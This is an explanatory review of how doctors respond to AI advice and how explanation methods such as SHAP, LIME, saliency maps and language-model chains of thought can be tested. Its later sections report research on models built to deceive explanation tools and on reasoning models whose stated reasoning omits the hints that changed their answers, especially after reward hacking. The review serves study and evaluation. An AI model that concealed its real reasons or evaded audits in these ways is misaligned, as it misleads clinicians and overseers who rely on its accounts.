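Some professional decisions are hard to check when they are made. A doctor who prescribes an antidepressant, unlike a radiologist looking for a tumour, has to predict how the patient will respond over the following weeks. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions came with a recommended treatment, and the researchers varied the form of explanation. They counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists.

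The recommendations did not significantly improve clinicians' accuracy. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation, clinicians were significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. The explanation may have made the recommendation seem reasonable without giving them any way to test it.

The experts' consensus is an imperfect standard because the patients were hypothetical, so nobody could observe whether the treatment worked. A clinician who disagreed with the panel may have had a defensible reason. But the experiment reproduces the situation of many prescribers, who have to choose a treatment before they know the outcome.

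Later studies have found more benefit from AI advice, but not from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with the AI's prediction and 88.5 per cent when they also saw a map of the pixels that had influenced the prediction. Only the improvement from adding the prediction was statistically significant, and practice may account for part of it because the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in order.

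### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons in fluent medical prose, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a heatmap, but the prose can also be fluent when the diagnosis is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested how physicians respond to wrong advice from a model. All the physicians had training in AI and were free to ignore the model. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, 50 physicians enrolled, and the graders did not know which group each physician was in.

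Physicians who received the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower. Their training did not fully protect them, which is a reason to doubt that the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias will achieve much by itself. But the trial had no group that worked without a model, so the gap does not show how much the flawed advice lowered scores compared with using no model. It includes both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of the help that correct advice would have given.

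*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats for a model's explanations of radiology cases. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary by HealthManagement, physicians diagnosed most accurately, and relied on the model more appropriately, when it set out its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions when it gave a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings.

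Doctors learn to write differential diagnoses in medical school, but a list of possible diseases gives a physician little to check, and every entry may sound reasonable. If a chain of reasoning begins with "the left lung shows a dense white area", she can compare that claim with the image. If the area is not there, she has found an error without having to solve the whole case. This would fit Fok and Weld's theory, although the experiment was not designed to test it.

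### Rejecting right advice

Most of these experiments focus on wrong advice, but doctors also ignore correct advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well on its own.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) studied this problem by asking 125 participants from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull in brain scans of 50 patients. Participants reviewed each patient in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. According to *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil,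 2026), which summarises the version later published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 50 participants were radiologists, the other 75 were other doctors or medical trainees, and the AI was right in 80 per cent of cases.

Participants lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than by accepting incorrect advice. They tended to reject correct advice when they were uncertain and so most needed help. Annotations made them reject correct advice less often and improved their performance, particularly on difficult cases with bleeding.

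The balance between underreliance and overreliance probably depends on how often the AI was right, which was in 40 of the 50 predictions. Suppose a doctor rejects 20 per cent of the right predictions and accepts half of the wrong ones. She makes eight errors through underreliance and five through overreliance, although she is much more likely to err when the prediction is wrong. If the AI had been right in only 25 of the 50 cases, she would have made five errors through underreliance and 12 or 13 through overreliance. The finding is therefore a poor guide to which error would be more common with a less accurate system.

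Yesil reports that correct advice with annotations raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 compared with no AI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With such advice, a doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time alone would be right about 88 per cent of the time. This figure covers only cases in which the AI was right, so it does not measure whether annotations helped anyone catch an error. Annotated advice did not significantly reduce reading time.

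The annotations may have worked better than Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps because a doctor can use them to check the prediction. If the system marks a spot and reports bleeding there, she can look at the spot without needing to know how the model found it. If the system wrongly reports that there is no bleeding, it has nothing to mark, and she would have to search the whole scan to catch the error.

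Underreliance also occurs outside brain scans. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports on more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart traces and endoscopy. They made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and appropriate reliance remained well below 50 per cent. Disuse of good advice was the more common and more damaging problem. Diagnosing first may have contributed to this disuse, because people may be reluctant to change an answer they have already committed to.

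These results are compatible with the trials of biased models and false suggestions, because the same doctor can follow a wrong score for one patient and overrule a correct score for the next.

### Why confidence is the wrong target

Some designers have treated doctors' lack of trust as the main obstacle. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) argue that a comprehensible model is useless unless people also trust it. They built a system that learned which information made clinicians most confident in a neural network.

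The network predicted whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. The decision support system around it could show a doctor various kinds of evidence, such as the size of the dataset, the network's accuracy, a simpler model that approximated it, or an interactive display of how the risk changed with each patient characteristic. The doctor then rated her confidence from 1 to 5. The system treated each sequence of evidence as an option and chose the one with the highest value of:

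average confidence so far + √(2 ln N / n)

*N* is the number of ratings collected so far, and *n* is the number of times the system has shown that sequence. The second term is large for sequences that few doctors have seen, so the system tries them before settling on one. This standard method is called UCB1. Lahav and colleagues used the doctor's rating as the reward.

Fourteen doctors used the system, and 30 machine learning experts guessed how confident an average doctor would be. The experts expected the most confidence from a sequence that included everything except the training method, but doctors rated four other sequences higher. The longest sequence produced less confidence than shorter ones. Lahav and colleagues acknowledge that they need more participants to get statistically significant results.

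The interactive display raised doctors' confidence considerably. Showing whether the patient had survived raised it only slightly, although this was the only information about an individual patient that revealed whether the prediction had been right. Someone designing a system to maximise confidence would have no reason to show outcomes if other information raised it more. Before the experiment, the researchers had asked three doctors which evidence mattered and dropped whatever seemed unlikely to increase trust. This process would probably remove a warning that the network does badly for a particular group of patients.

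The reward is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. Suppose a model is right for 70 per cent of patients and doctors rate their confidence in each prediction from 0 to 1. An alternative reward could compare this confidence, *c*, with the outcome, *y*, which is 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Reward = 1 − (c − y)²

Three doctors would then score as follows:

| Doctor's confidence | Average confidence | Average reward under the alternative |
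|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Always 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 when the model is right, 0.2 when it is wrong | 0.69 | 0.98 |

A system that selects evidence to maximise doctors' average confidence in its predictions would favour evidence that leads a doctor to believe every prediction. It would give the lowest rank to evidence that helps a doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones. Selecting evidence by how well doctors make that distinction would reverse the order, but it requires knowing the outcomes, which takes a year for a one-year prediction.

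Raising doctors' confidence in a model can improve decisions if the model is clearly better than they are and they reject too much of its advice, as in the brain scan experiment. Someone has to show first that both conditions hold. Lahav and colleagues' network ranked the patient who died above the one who survived in 72.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 69.3 per cent for the risk score that clinicians already used. This improvement is real but small, and it hardly justifies as much confidence as clinicians can come to place in an algorithm.

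Confidence is also a poor sign of whether people are making better decisions. In *Artificial intelligence assisted reader evaluation in acute CT*, clinicians who read head scans with AI found 89.7 per cent of critical abnormalities, up from 82.8 per cent without it. They also raised more false alarms, with specificity falling from 84.5 to 78.9 per cent. Their confidence did not change significantly.

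In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues studied clinicians estimating fetal age from ultrasound images. Explanations raised the clinicians' average confidence without changing how much they trusted or relied on the model. That average can hide differences between clinicians, some of whom performed worse with explanations than without them. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* likewise describes AI assistance that helped some radiologists and harmed others.

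### What doctors and patients prefer

Researchers often ask people which explanations they like, because this is much easier than measuring whether decisions improve. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), doctors and people standing in for patients read clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of the causes and mechanisms behind a diagnosis. The patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe how different facts would have changed the result.

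The difference makes sense given what each group has to do. A patient may want to know whether losing weight or stopping smoking would have changed the result, since she can act on the answer. A doctor has to decide whether the diagnosis is right, and a causal account lets her compare the proposed disease with the symptoms. But a satisfying account of a disease is not evidence that the patient has it, because an explanation of how pneumonia causes breathlessness would be equally true for a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure.

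Clinicians do not always perform better with the explanations they prefer. In a survey described in the 2026 review of medical imaging, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a common technique, highly for understandability and trust. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could not use the same technique to detect a biased model. Physicians in Spitzer and colleagues' study were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when the model used the format most familiar to them.

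People sometimes prefer the explanations that help them. Gaube and colleagues' participants, especially the novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than a bare prediction, and the annotations did improve their diagnoses. Their ratings alone could not have shown this benefit, since the clinicians in the Grad-CAM survey were just as favourable. A hospital choosing which explanation to buy would learn more by testing each version on its own doctors, using old cases with some planted errors.

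## How can an explanation be tested?

A hospital can test whether explanations help its doctors, but that test won't show whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Testing faithfulness requires knowing exactly what an explanation means, which differs between the common methods.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Suppose two models predict a patient's risk of sepsis from two findings: fever and a high level of lactate in the blood.

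| Patient | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither finding | 10% | 10% |
| Fever only | 20% | 30% |
| High lactate only | 30% | 40% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

Model A's prediction for a patient with both findings is 60 per cent, which is 50 points above the baseline of 10 per cent. Fever's share of those points depends on the order in which the findings are added. Fever adds 10 points if it comes first (from 10 to 20 per cent), but 30 points if it comes after lactate (from 30 to 60 per cent). The *Shapley value* is the average of a finding's contribution over all orders, so fever gets 20 points. Lactate adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it gets 30. The baseline and the two shares add up to the prediction (10 + 20 + 30 = 60).

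Lloyd Shapley devised this rule to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on it to create SHAP, now one of the most popular ways to explain a prediction. The share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

*M* is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set *S* of inputs other than *i*, including the empty set. *f(S)* is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

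Lundberg and Lee show that only the Shapley formula gives additive shares with three properties. The shares and the baseline add up to the prediction, a missing input gets no share, and an input's share never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present. These properties are good reasons to use Shapley values to divide up a prediction, but a user may need to know something else.

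### A correct attribution can still mislead

In model B, fever adds 20 points and lactate 30 regardless of which is added first, so the Shapley shares are the same as in model A. Suppose the doctor suspects that a faulty thermometer caused the fever reading and wants to know the patient's risk without the fever. That risk is 30 per cent in model A and 40 per cent in model B. If the software shows an alert at 35 per cent, correcting the reading would cancel the alert in model A but not in model B.

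A doctor might subtract fever's 20 points from 60 to work out what the model would predict without fever. The result, 40 per cent, is right for model B but wrong for model A, even though the attribution is correct for both. She would need to run the model on the same patient without fever.

Even the sign of a Shapley value can mislead. Lundberg and Lee describe a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with neither a fever nor a cough, 5 for a patient with only one of them, and 2 for a patient with both. For a patient with both, each symptom has a Shapley value of +1, the average of the change it makes when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). Curing this patient's cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, even though the cough's Shapley value is positive.

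Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit for this score between the symptoms. People's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with other attribution methods, which Lundberg and Lee count in its favour. But this is evidence only that SHAP is plausible, because people who divide the credit in the same way could make the same mistake about the cough.

### Compared with which patients?

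Most models cannot make a prediction with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other cases and averages the resulting predictions. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

Take the hospital score that gives 2 points for age over 75, 3 for fast breathing and 4 for low blood pressure. Suppose that half of the ward's patients are over 75, 20 per cent breathe fast and 25 per cent have low blood pressure, so the average score is 2.6. The 80-year-old with fast breathing and normal blood pressure scores 5. His SHAP values are:

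- Age: 2 × (1 − 0.5) = +1
- Breathing: 3 × (1 − 0.2) = +2.4
- Blood pressure: 4 × (0 − 0.25) = −1

These add up to 2.4, the difference between his score and the average. On a ward where every patient is over 75, his age would get a share of zero, although the formula would still give him 2 points for it. A nurse who did not know which patients the software used for comparison could conclude that the score ignores age.

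Correlated inputs cause another problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) distinguishes an observational and an interventional variant of Shapley values. The observational variant fills in missing inputs with values typical of patients like this one. If the model uses only lactate but feverish patients tend to have high lactate, fever gets some of the credit even though the model doesn't use it. The interventional variant avoids this by filling in missing inputs as if all inputs were independent, but it may run the model on very unlikely patients, such as a 20-year-old with an 80-year-old's medical history. Two hospitals could therefore run SHAP on the same model and get different numbers because they used different variants.

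The exact calculation also becomes impractical for models with many inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million combinations.

### LIME's local approximation

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a complex model near one case with a simple one. It works as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the case, each with some of its words, image patches or other components removed.
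2. Run the original model on every copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original case.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to these results, and show its weights as the explanation.

The linear model *g* should keep the weighted squared error as small as possible:

Error = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f(z)* is the original model's output for copy *z*, and *π(z)* is the weight given to that copy.

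LIME's result depends on how quickly the weights fall as the copies become less like the case. The patient with both findings in model A has only four possible copies. If they all count equally, LIME gives fever 20 points and lactate 30, the same as the Shapley shares. If each removed finding halves a copy's weight, LIME gives about 23 and 33. If nearly all the weight is on the closest copies, the figures approach 30 and 40, the drops in risk when fever or lactate alone is removed. In model B, LIME gives 20 and 30 whatever the weights.

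Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are a rule of thumb and that the explanation may not add up to the prediction. With equal weights, the linear model predicts a risk of 55 per cent for this patient instead of 60. But a LIME user who wants to know the effect of small changes to one patient can choose weights that suit that purpose.

Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that removing patches of an image cannot reveal when a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their brown tint. They add that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is very non-linear even near the case being explained. LIME can estimate how well its approximation fits the altered copies, and software could show users this estimate next to the explanation.

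### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency maps colour each pixel of an image according to its gradient, which is how much a neural network's output would change if the pixel became very slightly brighter. An important pixel can have a gradient close to zero. For example, if a network already assigns a probability of nearly 100% to pneumonia in an X-ray, a small change to one pixel may not affect that probability.

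*Integrated gradients* address this problem by starting from a baseline image, usually black, and adding up the gradients as the real image gradually fades in:

Importance = (x − x₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x₀ + α(x − x₀))/∂x dα

*S* is the network's output, *x* is the real image and *x₀* is the baseline. If the baseline is black, the first term is zero for every completely black pixel, so those pixels never get any importance. This could matter on a chest X-ray, where air looks dark and air in the wrong place can be a sign of disease.

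Other methods change the gradient calculation. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives sharp pictures. Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, where each value covers a larger area of the image, and produces a blurry heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map to make it sharper.

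### Randomising the model's weights

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new saliency map with the original.

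Maps made with plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, when the network's weights were randomized. Maps made with guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random, so they cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network has learned.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the values, which distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, became unrelated to those in the original map almost as soon as the randomising began. But in the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after several stages because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself. A person looking at the map could easily believe that the network had recognised the bird.

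Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of their training images with more than 95 per cent accuracy but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits. The researchers compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model. An outline of the lungs on an X-ray may likewise look like a sensible explanation just because it follows the edges in the image.

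This test is useful mainly for ruling methods out. A method passes if its map depends on the model's weights, even if the map describes them badly. Even a program that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern of colours would pass. Grad-CAM passed, but the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could not use it to recognise biased models.

Whether an explanation method fails a sanity check depends partly on how the test is set up. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. The original test may have been too strict for guided backpropagation, because in a photograph of a single bird, the bird is the obvious thing to outline whatever the network has learned.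 Another follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that results can also depend on how the weights are randomised.

Researchers still use the test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret, and found that the saliency maps changed a lot after randomisation. The paper takes this to suggest that the model really uses the highlighted regions. That goes further than the test allows, since it rules out only one way a map can be wrong.

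### Deleting inputs

Another test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Lundberg and Lee tested explanation methods this way on a network that classifies handwritten digits. They used each method to choose the pixels whose removal should turn an 8 into a 3, erased 20 per cent of the pixels and measured how far the output moved towards 3. The output moved further with methods whose values were closer to true Shapley values.

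Deleting part of the input checks an explanation against the model's actual behaviour, but the altered input is unnatural. If a researcher blacks out part of an X-ray, the pneumonia score may fall because the network has never seen a black square in a lung, not because the network was using that part of the lung.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a way around this called "Remove and Retrain". *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes it as retraining the model with and without the inputs that the explanation ranks as most important. The retrained model has been trained on data with gaps, but it is also a different model. Suppose a hospital records each patient's pulse from two devices and the original model uses only the first. If the researcher deletes the first reading, the retrained model can switch to the second and do just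 as well, so the first reading looks unimportant. Krishna and colleagues add that people often need explanations for models they cannot access and so cannot retrain.

Deletion tests also mostly check whether an explanation ranks the inputs in the right order. In both sepsis models, removing lactate lowers the predicted risk more than removing fever does, and the Shapley shares rank lactate first. The shares would therefore pass the test for model A, even though they understate how much the predicted risk changes when the doctor corrects the fever reading.

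### Planting a known cause

Deletion and randomisation tests are indirect because nobody knows the right explanation. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model when they already know which inputs it relies on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words from each product review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90 per cent of these words on average. This is a good result, but people can read such simple classifiers without LIME, and this measure does not show whether LIME gave each word the right weight.

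In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that all the wolves and none of the huskies stood in snow. The classifier learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After LIME highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

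The conditions in this experiment were favourable, though people often cite it as proof that explanations expose bad models. The clue was easy to see, both mistakes pointed to it, and nearly half of the students had already suspected it. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a more realistic task. Their models estimated age groups from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty. They counted a model as flawed if adding this signal to other images made it choose that class more than 85 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for a sound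 model.

They then measured how closely each saliency map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the planted signal. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak match, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The results for hand X-rays with a hospital tag were:

| Method | Flawed model, which used the tag | Sound model, which ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
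| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not be sure that anything was wrong. For dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the model that did not rely on it (0.76) than in the one that did (0.71).

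Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation test, was the best at highlighting the tag in flawed models. A sharp map that picks out distinct objects will naturally pick out a tag. These conflicting results are a reason not to choose a method based on a single test.

All these figures are for an engineer who has an X-ray with a tag on it and is looking for tags. If she examines images without tags, no map can highlight one, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the methods did not reliably reveal the flaw. The methods also did badly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. In real hospitals, the false clue might be something just as hard to see, such as a slight difference in contrast between two scanners.

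The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some saw only predictions, and others also saw one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or scores for how much the model relied on particular concepts. Among people who did not know about the planted signal, the median rating for the flawed model was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds, so no group clearly rejected it. Among those who knew about possible false clues, only the group with concept scores rejected it, with a median of 2.

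The explanations gave some help to people who received no warning. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps or concept scores gave the sound model a median rating of 4 and the flawed one a median of 3. But a median of 3 on this scale would not stop a hospital from buying a bad model. Concept scores also require someone to name the concept in advance, so a person who has never thought of hospital tags will not test for them.

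*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure, which applies to all types of explanation, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown false clues. Explanations may well contain traces of a flaw that a statistical comparison can detect. It is harder to know whether a person looking at one model's explanations would notice these traces, and the experiment with 200 people is more relevant to that question.

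### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' markings

Researchers can ask radiologists to mark the disease on a scan, then check whether the heatmap, or saliency map, highlights the same place. Saporta and colleagues did this for chest X-rays and found that saliency maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did.

A common measure is *intersection over union*, the area that both the map and the radiologist marked divided by the area that either marked. If each marks 100 pixels and they share 84, the result is 84 ÷ 116, or about 0.72. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average of 0.72 for Grad-CAM on 912 CT images. The few lesions that the maps missed or barely highlighted were mostly very small or low in contrast, the kind that a radiologist is most likely to need help with.

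A close match is reassuring, but the comparison tests two things at once, whether the model relied on the disease and whether the map shows what the model relied on. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map will highlight the tag and score badly, while an unfaithful map that highlights bright lumps could score well with the same model. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the model or the map is at fault, and a high score doesn't prove that either is sound.

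Ratings by clinicians have the same problem. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a model for chest X-rays, clinicians gave 100 heatmaps an average of 4.39 out of 5 for plausibility, and saw signs that the model had attended to irrelevant artefacts in 9 per cent. All 100 heatmaps came from correct classifications, so the ratings can't show whether heatmaps look less plausible when the model is wrong, as they would need to for a doctor to use them as a warning.

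### When explanations disagree

A data scientist who runs several explanation methods on one prediction may get different answers. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists in US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which an earlier bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one explanation and against it according to another.

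Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients. One of their measures, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require these inputs to have the same order or sign.

For a neural network that predicted whether defendants had a high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods seemed to agree somewhat more on which inputs belonged in the top five, but the network had only seven inputs. Any two top-five lists therefore shared at least three inputs, so agreement could not fall below 60 per cent. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where every word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one in ten of the top words had the same rank.

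For photographs, agreement between the methods varied with the size of the parts compared. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly (a correlation of 0.90). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad ranked single pixels, and their rankings were practically unrelated (0.001).

Disagreement between methods does not prove that any of them is wrong. In model A of the sepsis example, fever's share of the prediction is 20 points and removing it lowers the predicted risk by 30 points, and both figures are correct. The danger is that people do not know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists. In 86 per cent of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

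Agreement between explanation methods would not show that their explanations are right either, because the methods can share a weakness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This could be useful if it produces models that behave more simply, but a developer who can adjust the level of agreement can no longer use it as independent evidence that the explanations are right.

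### Explanations made to look harmless

A developer may also have a reason to hide how a model works. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that someone can build a biased model for which LIME and SHAP give explanations that don't reveal the bias. Both methods explain a model by running it on altered cases, which often look unlike real ones. A model that detects the difference can discriminate against real applicants while giving unbiased outputs on the altered cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

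The loan officer who sees these explanations cannot detect the deception. An auditor has a better chance of detecting it if she ignores the explanations and compares the model's decisions for real applicants who differ in race but are otherwise similar. Testing an explanation method on models that weren't built to deceive offers little protection, because the method may work well in general and fail only on a model designed to defeat it.

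### Testing explanations with people

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation for explanations, which Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, illustrates with software that finds fractures on X-rays:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation tests the explanation with real users on the real task. Radiologists would use the software to look for fractures.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives laypeople a simpler task, which is cheaper and makes it easier to find participants. Ward's example is choosing the best of several explanations.
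- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people and uses a substitute measure, such as the depth of a decision tree. It works best if earlier experiments have shown that people understand this kind of model.

Randomising weights, deleting inputs and measuring overlap with radiologists' markings are all functionally grounded tests. They are easy enough to repeat on thousands of cases, and recent studies of new medical and image models report their results. This is an improvement on showing readers a few attractive heatmaps. But these studies mostly test one method on their own model, so a hospital cannot use them to rank the methods on the market.

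Asking people to choose the best explanation, as in Ward's example, mainly measures what they like. A more demanding human-grounded test measures whether they can predict the system's outputs. The researcher shows participants some cases with outputs and explanations, then gives them new cases with the output hidden and asks them to predict it. A comparison group sees the same cases and outputs without explanations, because people can learn a lot from the outputs alone. The researcher must also leave explanations out of the new cases if they would give away the answer.

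Suppose participants see that one of the sepsis models gives a patient with fever and high lactate a risk of 60 per cent, with 20 points for fever and 30 for lactate. The researcher then asks about a patient who has only high lactate. Most people would probably subtract 20 from 60 and answer 40 per cent, which is right for model B but ten points too high for model A. This test can catch that misunderstanding, but faithfulness tests that check only the ranking of the inputs would miss it.

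People who can predict a system's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong, as in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartment prices. Testing whether users can predict the output therefore cannot replace planting errors and testing whether users notice them.

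## Can a language model's account of its reasoning be checked?

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether and when a pregnant patient with high blood pressure should start taking low-dose aspirin. The model recommends 81 mg a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy and explains that this reduces the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication involving high blood pressure. The explanation makes medical sense, but the doctor cannot tell from it what led the model to its recommendation.

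SHAP values and heatmaps are calculated separately from the model's output, but a language model generates its reasons by the same process as its advice, adding a word or part of a word at a time based on the text so far. Whatever leads it to a wrong recommendation can therefore also lead it to reasons that fit the recommendation, so fluent reasons are not independent evidence. Even physicians with training in AI scored lower when a model's advice contained errors.

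The doctor may see several kinds of text with the recommendation:

- a *rationale*, which the model writes after its answer;
- a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning that the model writes before its answer;
- *citations* to outside sources, such as a guideline on high blood pressure.

### Reasons before and after the answer

The text of the rationale cannot have influenced the answer, because the model had already written "81 mg a day from 12 weeks". The doctor can check the rationale's medical statements against what she knows or a textbook. If they are true, she has learned something about aspirin, but she still doesn't know whether those facts influenced the recommendation.

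A chain of thought can influence the answer, since the model generates the answer from all the text before it. But the chain may still be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. The question alone may already determine the answer, so that the steps only justify it. The model may need the extra computation that writing the steps allows, even though the words do not describe that computation. Or the choice and order of words may carry information that an ordinary reader cannot see.

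The doctor may not get to read the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. If a product shows her a summary instead, she also has to trust the summary.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is leaving something out by planting an influence on the answer and checking whether the text mentions it. The approach goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin and colleagues added prompt features that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the position of the correct options or an opinion attributed to an authority. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that these features systematically changed the models' answers, but the explanations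 did not mention them.

Later studies use the test as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count the share of these in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In the aspirin example, the doctor might mention that a colleague recommends waiting until 20 weeks. If the model then changes its recommendation to 20 weeks and gives a medical argument for it without mentioning the colleague, its stated reasoning has left out what changed the answer.

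In 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a doctor cannot assume that detailed reasoning is complete. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

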